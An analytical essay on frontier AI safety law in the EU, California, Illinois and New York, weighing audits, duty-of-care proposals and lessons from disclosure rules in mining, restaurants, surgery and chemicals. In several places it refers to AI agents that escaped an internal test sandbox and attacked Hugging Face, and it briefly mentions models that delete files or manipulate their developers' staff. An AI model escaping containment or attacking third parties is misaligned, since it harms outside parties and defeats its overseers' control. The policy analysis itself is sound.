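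The effects of events in the summer of 2026 are especially hard to separate. In less than five weeks, OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack and announced its concerns about Astra, the AI Office gained its powers and sent its first questions, and California legislators held a hearing. A company that paused its work then might have done so because of the attack, the new fines, the hearing or its own engineers' fears.

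US federal action is another possible cause. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used export-control powers in June to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. A developer that delayed a powerful cyber model in September might have been responding to federal action rather than to EU or California rules.

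The companies' own explanations are of limited help. Companies readily name the laws when they publish compliance documents, but they explain decisions about models in terms of safety, competition or technical difficulty. They have reason to do this whether or not a law influenced the decision, because a company that says it paused out of concern for safety looks more responsible than one that says its lawyers insisted. A company's failure to mention a law is therefore weak evidence that the law played no part.

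### Comparisons that could help

Meta is the only prominent Western company that refused to sign the EU Code, so comparing signatories with non-signatories means relying largely on one company. On the Future of Life Institute's index, the five signatories that it graded (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral) have an average score of 1.59, against 1.32 for Meta. The signatories' scores vary widely, and Meta scores well above xAI and Mistral. Meta is also the only company whose grade rose.

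This gives little support to the idea that signing improves a company's conduct. It is also a poor test of Article 55, because Meta has the same duties as the signatories under it. Mistral's last place is also hard to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company has written a safety framework. It has not published one, but the Code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to send their full frameworks to the AI Office.

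Eight companies appear in both editions of the index. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, as SB 53 took effect, one of the five companies subject to the Act improved its grade, two kept the same grade and two received lower ones. Of the three Chinese companies, one kept the same grade and two received lower ones. The covered companies did slightly better, as one would expect if the law helped. But a single different grade could remove the difference, and the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between editions. The evidence also ends in June, before the July attack and the start of European fines.

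The most informative comparison would be between the safeguards a company promised and those it had on a given day. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is the clearest public attempt at this, and it stalled over what the company had promised. In another case, from the index, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work on a model only after "some period of broad internal use". In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test, the institute published its recommendation that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use.

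To tell whether the duties changed what developers did, a researcher would need access logs, the dates on which safeguards went live and the internal messages in which staff discussed a launch. The AI Office can now demand much of this from a provider, but it must keep confidential information secret. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could bring some of it into open court. If an email showed a manager postponing a test because the company's SB 53 framework forbade it, that would be better evidence of SB 53's effect than any comparison of grades.

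## Laws and proposals that add audits or a duty of care

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to open internal records to an independent auditor every year. California and New York, the other two states with frontier AI laws, do not require this, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature voted in 2025 to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the version that takes effect in January 2027 does not include this ban.

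Ziosi and colleagues observed that California's SB 53 inspired the other two laws. Both states copied its definition of catastrophic risk, its thresholds and its four kinds of critical safety incident. They shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably still fall outside the definition in all three states.

### Illinois: an audit of the developer's own promises

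Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor by 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The duty to write and follow a framework also begins in January 2028, so the first auditors may have little past conduct to examine.

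The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did, but not whether the framework was good enough. The law firm Akerman compared the Act to federal securities law, because Illinois requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge which models are good or bad.

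Suppose a company's framework requires two senior managers to approve the release of any model that completes more than 60% of a set of simulated break-ins. Its new model completes 70%, but only one manager approves its release. The auditor must describe the deviation and the company's explanation for it. If the company had set the threshold at 95%, the auditor would have no deviation to report, even if she thought the threshold reckless. The Act also requires her to recommend improvements where applicable, but only to how the company ensures its own compliance.

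The audit goes a little further on internal controls, which the auditor must assess in detail, including whether the company has given the senior staff responsible for compliance enough power. This could expose a problem like the one the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted at Google DeepMind, where it was unclear who could halt a release without the executives' approval.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who request access also receive a redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public-records law, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation.

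An audit that finds a breach does not oblige the developer to fix the problem, delay a release or withdraw a model. The developer can be penalized for failing to hire an auditor, but not for a bad audit result. The Attorney General would have to sue over the breach itself, such as the missing signature. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit still helps the state a great deal because it reveals the breach, whereas in California the Attorney General would first have to learn about it from a journalist or an employee.

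### New York: the release ban that did not survive

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, contained two risk-mitigation duties when the legislature passed it. It required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model, and it prohibited the developer from deploying the model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a human did it.

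Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one close to SB 53.

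| Subject | As the legislature passed it in 2025 | As it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Appropriate ones, to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Release | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit beyond the developer's own framework |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
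| Incidents to report | Include theft of weights or a model acting on its own, if this shows an increased risk of critical harm | The same four kinds as in SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | The Attorney General could seek an injunction | No such provision |
| Independent audit | None | None |

Hochul's concern about specificity was valid. The bill did not define "appropriate" or "unreasonable", so a developer could not have known in advance how small a chance of 100 deaths a court would tolerate. But legislators could have addressed this by listing what a court should consider, such as the strength of the tests and the cost of further safeguards. They removed the duty instead, and the new law leaves each developer to decide what is reasonable.

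The original ban was also limited to "deploying" a model, which included using it inside the company but not training or evaluating it. It therefore would not have covered the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. The reporting duty might have covered the escape, but this is about as debatable as it is for SB 1047's reporting duty.

New York kept or added a few provisions that California lacks. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas SB 53 only requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" it. A company whose framework restricts access to weights "according to business need" would find that wording harder to defend in New York. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write rules. The office can demand more reports and publications, but the Act gives it no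 express power to set a safety standard.

A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with this office. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so although the requirement resembles a licence, a company could file correctly without having tested anything.

### California: standards for auditors nobody has to hire

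On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Such an organisation must have the expertise to assess an AI system's risks and stay independent of the company it assesses. Developers do not have to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

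According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to publish minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded its requirements. Auditors could then have measured a model against those standards, not only against its developer's framework. Under the final law, the agency instead sets criteria for auditors by consulting working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and by considering existing standards.

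The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

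Illinois will therefore start requiring audits on the day of California's deadline for finishing its auditor criteria, a year before California's registry has to open. The first reports from Illinois will probably influence California's standards more than the reverse.

### How an audit can make a company reduce a risk

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the Illinois audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Whether the audit makes a model safer depends on what the company has promised. If its framework requires filters that block questions about growing pathogens, an auditor can check that the filters are running. A company that has switched them off is in breach of the Act even if it openly admits doing so, so the process duty now works like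 a risk-mitigation duty for that company.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, an audit gives a company more reason to keep its promise by raising *P2*, the expected penalty for not following through. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, *P2* is at most $100,000 for a first violation. If the Illinois audit raised that chance to eight in ten, *P2* would rise to at most $800,000 for a first violation and $2.4 million for a later one. A repeat offender would then have reason to run a promised test that costs $2 million, but not to delay a launch at a cost of $50 million. For decisions of that size, the company would have to fear customers' or investors' reactions to the published report more than the penalty.

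A higher *P2* also gives a developer more reason to keep its framework vague. Illinois allows this because its list of subjects uses California's undemanding verb "approaches". New York requires detail but not an audit. A law that required both would make it harder for a developer to avoid a bad report by promising little.

Legislators can also remove the developer's discretion by requiring the auditor to apply an outside standard. If that standard required a model to withstand 500 hours of expert attacks on its filters, a developer whose model failed would have to improve the filters to pass. The audit works as a mitigation duty only if failing it has a consequence, such as a penalty or a ban on release.

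Lawsuits could also put pressure on developers. Under SB 813, a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive. This gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits, since a good audit would help them show that they were careful. But a bad audit could be used against them. If an auditor warned in March that a sandbox was not secure and the company kept using it until an agent escaped in June, the company would find it very hard to argue that it could not have known about the problem.

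### How an audit can fail

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result, but it does not stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. Losing a client would hurt an auditor more here than in an ordinary market because there are so few possible clients. Press and think-tank counts put the number of companies subject to SB 53, which uses the same thresholds, at between five and eight, so an auditor that offended one of them could lose up to a fifth of its market.

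The state could choose the auditors itself and charge the developers. Illinois already plans to bill large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect the money for audits the same way.

An auditor may also hope for a job with the company being audited. California's AB 1405 forbids an auditor to seek or accept one while taking part in the audit. An earlier version would have extended the ban for 12 months afterwards, but the official summary of the final law omits that period. A longer ban would have discouraged some qualified people from becoming auditors, because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them and many of those would like to work for a developer at some point.

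Auditors need to know what counts as passing. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have spent decades working out how many invoices to sample before they can vouch for a company's books, but nobody has settled how long testers should try to draw out a model's ability to make a pathogen. If a company promises "thorough" testing in its framework, one auditor may accept two days of prompts and another may expect six weeks of laboratory work. Both could certify substantial compliance in good faith, and a reader comparing their reports would learn very little about which company tested better.

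Restrictions on access can also hinder audits. Under the Illinois Act, an auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Without notes, an auditor will struggle to compare a list of 40 authorised employees with months of access logs. There is good reason for tight security, since an auditor's laptop containing details of a company's defences would be worth stealing. The developer could address that concern by letting auditors take notes that stay on site, but the Act does not require it to.

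The EU's rules give evaluators much stronger powers. The AI Office's evaluators can have every level of access that a company gives its own employees, and they choose what to investigate. METR and Redwood had neither right when they examined the July attack, and they accepted OpenAI's limits on what they could judge.

An annual audit is also slow. A developer could release a model in January in breach of its own framework and not receive the auditor's report until December, when it might already have replaced the model. The audit can deter later breaches but comes too late to prevent that release. The Code of Practice handles this better by requiring outside testing before release, though it allows exceptions and binds only its signatories.

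### OpenAI's proposed amendments to SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The proposal would add duties that do not depend on a company's own framework. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

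Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI defined a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models cannot bypass the company's internal controls. A developer that did not monitor its test environment would breach such a rule even if its framework promised no monitoring and it had disclosed this publicly.

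OpenAI's definition fits the July attack closely, and legislators who adopted it unchanged would have a good rule against a repeat. It does not require death, injury or $1 billion in damage, and the word "could" would cover failed attempts. But it leaves out a model that helps a person make a weapon or manipulates its own developer's employees. It might also leave out a model that disabled a power station without reading any confidential data, depending on how a court interpreted the wording.

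The rule would also need to define "monitoring" more precisely. A company could comply by recording everything its agents do and reading the logs a week later, when the attack on Hugging Face would already have been over. To reduce the risk, the rule would have to set a time limit for somebody to notice and stop the agent.

In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that it also backed four California bills, including those on independent assessments and auditors. In a policy post, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. No American state has such a standard, and OpenAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 did not include one.

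### A federal duty of care

In the second week of September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to impose a duty of care on frontier developers, according to the opinion blog AI Central. The bill would go beyond disclosure by requiring developers to design products that minimise catastrophic risks and to submit to federal assessments. A blog's description of a draft is weak evidence of what Congress might eventually vote on. OpenAI's plan for national rules consisted of testing standards, independent audits and incident reporting.

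Like SB 1047, such a bill would compare a developer's conduct with that of a careful developer, whatever its own framework contains. American judges sometimes explain carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. By that formula, a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and removes a one-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster. The probability multiplied by the harm is $50 million, so a careful developer would pay for the safeguard.

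Nobody can measure *P* for a frontier model with that precision. If the true probability were one in 10,000, *P* × *L* would be $5 million and the developer could reasonably omit the safeguard. A court would have to choose between the two figures after hearing experts paid by the parties. Audits could help by recording what a developer knew at the time and what its competitors were doing, so the two kinds of proposal work better together than either does alone.

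A duty to "minimise" risk, if the final bill used that word, would be stricter than reasonable care. Taken literally, it would require a developer to keep every dangerous model off the market, because an unreleased model is nearly always less risky than a released one. Courts would probably read it as a duty to minimise risk so far as is reasonable, which would again mean comparing the burden of precautions (*B*) with the expected harm (*P* × *L*).

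### The White House accord and other voluntary pacts

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord covers some of the same subjects as the Illinois Act, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If a signatory dismissed its auditor, the federal government could not seek a penalty under the accord, though from 2028 the company could owe up to $1 million in Illinois.

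The accord may still have some legal effect through the companies' own statements. If a signatory falsely told the public that an outside auditor had checked its controls, California's Attorney General could treat the claim as deceptive, as he has done with OpenAI's assurances about its sandboxes.

Weeks earlier, Wiener and the legislators behind the other two state laws had proposed their own voluntary pact on the pace of development. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they called the summer's incidents a warning shot. KTVU reported that they did not regard the pact as a replacement for government action. The pact might require more of a developer than any of their three statutes, because it could slow development itself.

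### Do these duties favour the largest developers?

AI Central argued that audits and a duty of care would protect the companies that caused the problem. A large developer already has lawyers and compliance staff, whereas a smaller one would have to hire them. An expert quoted by Fortune similarly said that OpenAI's proposed amendments might preserve its head start by hindering competitors. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, so a rule requiring similar measures would probably cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had not begun.

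The revenue threshold in the state laws partly addresses the objection that audits burden smaller companies more. The Illinois audit applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up below that level does not need an auditor, however large its model is. Companies just above the threshold would still bear a larger burden relative to their revenue. If an audit cost $3 million, it would take 0.5% of the revenue of a company earning $600 million, but only 0.015% of the revenue of one earning $20 billion. Legislators could reduce the difference by making audits simpler for companies with fewer models, though a small company with one very dangerous model would still need a thorough audit.

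AI Central also objected that developers of open-weight models have no central organisation in which an evaluator could work. That may be true of a loose group of volunteers, but not of a company such as DeepSeek, which could admit evaluators before it publishes a model's weights. A duty to monitor or withdraw the model after publication is a harder problem, because the developer could not meet it. A duty of care could therefore burden open release more heavily, but partly because open release removes safeguards that a careful developer might need.

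Illinois legislators had passed their audit requirement in May, before the July attack, and New York's had passed their ban on unreasonably risky releases the year before, so the blog's claim that the companies largely wrote the response to the attack is only partly right. The industry's influence is easier to see in New York, which dropped that ban from the RAISE Act and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation by 90% after companies lobbied against the original bill. A company that wanted a barrier against smaller competitors would have had little reason to fight the original bill, because its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

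## What disclosure and risk-planning rules did in other industries

Frontier AI law is too new, and covers too few companies, for anyone to measure its effect with much confidence. But mines, hospitals, restaurants and chemical plants have had disclosure or process duties for decades. In several of these industries, a rule applied to some firms and not to similar ones, so researchers could compare the two groups. Disclosure changed conduct in some cases, but in one of them it left sick people worse off, and later research has weakened the evidence for the best-known success.

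### Disclosure added to existing safety rules

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law about financial markets. It requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly publicly traded companies, to include their mines' serious safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths in their financial reports. The clause added no safety rule. It also added hardly any new information, because the government's mine-safety agency had been putting the same records on its website since 2000.

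Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with 23,533 whose owners did not. They subtracted the change at the second group from the change at the first to remove the effect of anything that helped all mines equally, such as better equipment. By this measure, violations per hour of inspection fell by 11%, and injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept one off work for at least a week fell by 13%.

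The covered coal mines also produced about 7% less coal per hour worked, which raised labour costs by roughly 0.9% of revenue. This makes the safety result more believable, since paperwork alone would hardly slow a mine down that much.

Republishing known facts had an effect, probably because they had been hard to compile. Before 2010, an investor who wanted a company's safety record had to find out which subsidiaries it owned and add up their mines one by one. Now, when inspectors order miners out of an imminent danger, most owners have four business days to announce it to the SEC. Christensen and colleagues found that such an announcement lowered the owner's share price by 0.41% on average over two days, and a company's first by about 2%. Before the law, when the agency only posted these orders on its website, share prices did not measurably react. The price evidence is weaker than the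 injury evidence because it rests on about 200 announcements and several of the results are only marginally significant.

Minor violations, which owners don't have to disclose, also fell, which suggests that inspectors hadn't simply become more lenient about serious violations once they knew investors would see them. The disaster itself might also have frightened listed companies more than private ones. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that followed another mining disaster and applied to all mines, and found that the two groups had reacted to it alike. This is evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't prove that they would also have reacted alike in 2010.

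The study is good evidence that disclosure can strengthen safety rules, but not that it can replace them. Mine owners already had to obey detailed rules, and inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year. California's SB 53 has no such rules or inspectors. Mine owners must also report any serious violation, however small it is relative to their business, whereas California officials decided that the July attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

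### When the figures improve more than the conduct

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving restaurants letter grades, based on its hygiene inspections, on cards for their windows. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose by about 5%. A restaurant with an A took in 5% more than one with a B, although revenue had not responded to inspection scores before the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

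That last figure became a standard argument for disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the paper appeared in 2003. People cited the 2003 paper in 61% of the local debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

Ho and colleagues also reran the analysis on hospital records from 1983 to 2009, where the original had used 1995 to 1999. In the longer record, they found one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It hit Southern California before grading began, and admissions then dropped sharply across the region. When they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading rules, they found almost the same "effect".

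Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, argued that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They conceded that the decline was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that grading might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. This may have happened to some extent, but restaurants there would have had to improve about as much as those in Los Angeles without posting grades, and the end of a regional outbreak is a simpler explanation.

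Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. Diners probably do respond to grades, but it is less clear that kitchens became cleaner, because a score can also rise when an inspector is generous. Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge*, covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, reports that his work found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

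Surgeons could improve their figures in a more harmful way, by turning away patients who looked likely to die. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states also named individual surgeons. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that no database records, so a surgeon could still improve her rate by choosing patients as well as by operating better. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said they had begun to accept only healthier candidates.

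Dranove and colleagues wanted to see what happened to the patients whom surgeons turned away, so they studied elderly heart attack patients whether or not those patients had surgery. Surgeons' decisions about whom to operate on therefore didn't affect who was in the study. The records covered about 1.77 million cases from 1987 to 1994, and the comparison group was the other states.

Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill than those elsewhere, judging by their hospital care in the previous year, but heart-attack patients as a whole did not. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was mixed. The one clear benefit was that teaching hospitals treated more of the sickest patients.

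These results cover only the first few years, and surgeons may have improved later. Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements, but most had looked only at patients who had the operation. A hospital's death rate for surgery will fall if the sickest patients don't have surgery, even if more of them die.

### Factories that had to report and factories that had to plan

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986 in response to the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India (*Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*). Factories above a certain size report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, called the inventory a success because releases of the listed chemicals fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995.

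There is no comparison group to show how much of the 45% fall was due to disclosure. Bui and Kapon (2011) pointed out in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* that about half of the reported releases by weight are of substances that the Clean Air Act also regulates. They listed two studies that found strong evidence of the inventory's effect and two that found little or none. In a separate study of petroleum refineries, Bui had concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but did not cause it alone.

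The factories also report their own figures, so a drop in reported releases may partly reflect less honest reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper, explains that rules to improve monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. In Bui and Kapon's data, factories responded to penalties for non-reporting only when regulators could easily monitor the chemical.

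The evidence is better for a later rule, which since 2010 has required American power plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their greenhouse gas emissions publicly. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, estimated that these plants cut their emission rates by 7%. The study compared them with plants below the threshold, which may differ from larger plants in other ways.

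The closest parallel to an AI safety framework is a duty to plan. In the 1990s fourteen US states began requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to develop goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The Massachusetts law described earlier is of this kind, and it does not require a factory to carry out its plan. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 factories in total. The factories that had to plan reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste.

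This is encouraging for process duties, but it depends on the same self-reported inventory, and when chemicals are measured by total weight, a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a deadly poison. Residents of states that pass such laws may also press factories to clean up even without them.

Another reason to expect less from planning in AI is that it is less likely to reveal savings. Massachusetts could expect many factories to find savings once they looked, because a factory pays for its chemicals and often pays again to dispose of them. An AI developer that studies its catastrophic risks is more likely to find that it needs a stronger sandbox, a filter that annoys customers or a delayed launch. Some of these measures protect the developer too, but many cost it money and mainly benefit other people, so a duty to plan is less likely to change its conduct by itself.

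Practical help may also achieve more than a duty alone. Bui and Kapon followed nearly 6,500 factories for 16 years and estimated that state pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by 11% to 15%. These programmes included technical advice, seminars and grants, as well as fees and penalties. Factories also benefited from advice given to others in their industry. If some AI developers run insecure test environments because they don't know how to build better ones, a government could help by sharing good designs.

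### Permission to operate: safety cases after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry works under a stricter kind of duty. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, regulations made in 1992 required offshore operators to prepare a safety case for each installation. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the installation is safe enough to run. The operator must identify whatever could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risks as low as is reasonably practicable. In British law, this means taking a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

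An offshore operator sends its safety case to the regulator and may not operate the installation until the regulator accepts it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires no such approval, so if the AI Office and a developer disagree about an uncertain risk, the model can stay on sale while the Office builds its argument.

It is hard to tell how much the safety-case duty achieved. It covered all British installations, so there were no similar platforms in the same waters to compare them with. No platform accident as deadly as Piper Alpha has occurred there since, but none had occurred in the decades before it either. Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator in 1991, and operators rebuilt equipment after the disaster, so several changes could account for any improvement.

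Safety cases can also fail badly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, treated the case as paperwork, and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

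A similar regime for frontier AI would need a regulator able to recognise a bad argument. Engineers can calculate how long a steel wall will withstand an oil fire, but nobody can calculate as reliably whether a model will escape from a sandbox. The regulator could still refuse permission when the evidence is too weak, but it would have to decide how strict to be, because demanding proof that nobody can supply would amount to a ban.

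### When disclosure changes conduct

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have argued that mandated disclosure seldom works in any field and has been a "spectacular failure" (quoted by Ho and colleagues). They say people receive far more disclosures than they have time to read, often don't understand them, and may sensibly decide that a given choice isn't worth the effort. Each new notice also competes for attention with earlier ones. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks cheap and provokes less opposition than a direct rule.

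In their 2007 work on "targeted transparency", Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil accepted that many disclosure rules fail. But they argued that a rule can work if it gives people simple, relevant information when they are making a decision. If enough people then choose differently, the company has a reason to change. Their model case was the Los Angeles restaurant card, so Ho and colleagues' findings weaken their argument.

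In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to display hygiene scores where people were already choosing a restaurant. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A more prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by another 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

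The mine study supports disclosure in a different way. Very few members of the public read a mining company's SEC filings, but fund managers and analysts do, and they can sell the shares. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is therefore strong against notices to busy consumers but weaker against reports to professionals.

Judging from these cases, disclosure seems to improve conduct when somebody reads the information, that reader can respond in a way the company cares about, and the company finds it easier to improve its conduct than its reported figures.

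| Rule | Who could respond, and how | Where the figures came from | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records | Investors, by selling shares | Government inspectors | Fewer violations and injuries |
| Restaurant grades | Diners, by eating elsewhere | Government inspectors | Higher scores; effect on illness doubtful |
| Surgeons' report cards | Patients and their doctors, by choosing another hospital | Outcomes for patients the surgeon had accepted | Healthier patients had more surgery; sicker ones fared worse |
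| Toxics Release Inventory | Neighbours, journalists and investors, by applying pressure | The factories | Lower reported releases; cause disputed |

### Who would act on a catastrophic-risk report

Outside groups do read frontier developers' safety reports. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework closely enough to allege a breach, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade such documents twice a year. These groups can embarrass a company, but they can't withdraw much money from it.

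Customers can, but they have less reason to, because the dangers SB 53 mainly addresses fall largely on people who are not customers. A diner who ignores a bad hygiene grade may be ill the next day. But if a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, a company that uses the same model to write software is harmed only if it is among the victims. The company might care about a report that the model disobeys instructions or deletes files, since that could happen in its own offices.

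Customers would also struggle to compare developers. A restaurant card reduces an inspection to one letter, on a scale shared by all restaurants. AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so a customer can't tell whether "High" at one company is worse than the second tier at another.

Investors are more promising, because mine investors responded to dangers that threatened miners rather than themselves. They may have expected fines and closures, or disliked owning an unsafe mine. If a listed AI developer worth $1 trillion lost 0.41% of its value after a bad safety report, its shareholders would lose $4.1 billion, 4,100 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

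But share prices may not react this way. Christensen and colleagues found that reactions were generally stronger for companies whose main business was mining. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a worrying model report might hardly affect their share price. A report that a model can break into well-defended networks is also evidence that the model is very capable, which may lead some investors to buy more shares, whereas bad safety news about a mine doesn't suggest that its coal is any better. As of early December 2026, no published study was known to have measured how investors or customers respond to developers' catastrophic-risk reports.

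A company's own managers are another audience. Christensen and colleagues suggested that certifying their company's financial reports every quarter may draw executives' attention to safety records they would otherwise leave to others. SB 53 could have a similar effect if an executive has to approve a summary of a model's risks before release. This would work even if nobody outside the company read the summary, but only if the executive was willing to act on it.

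Officials can also read the reports and respond with new laws, which is the main hope of those who defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Legislating is a much slower response than selling shares, and it depends on officials receiving the facts that matter.

### Tests that developers set for themselves

The third condition looks hardest to meet. Under SB 53 a developer chooses the dangerous-capability tests, usually runs them itself and summarises the results, whereas restaurants do not inspect or grade their own kitchens.

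A developer can also improve its results by choosing its tests, as surgeons can by choosing their patients. Suppose a developer has ten tests of whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and its model reaches a worrying score on three. It could drop those three for the next model and explain, perhaps sincerely, that they were poor tests. Its reports would then look better even if the next model were more dangerous.

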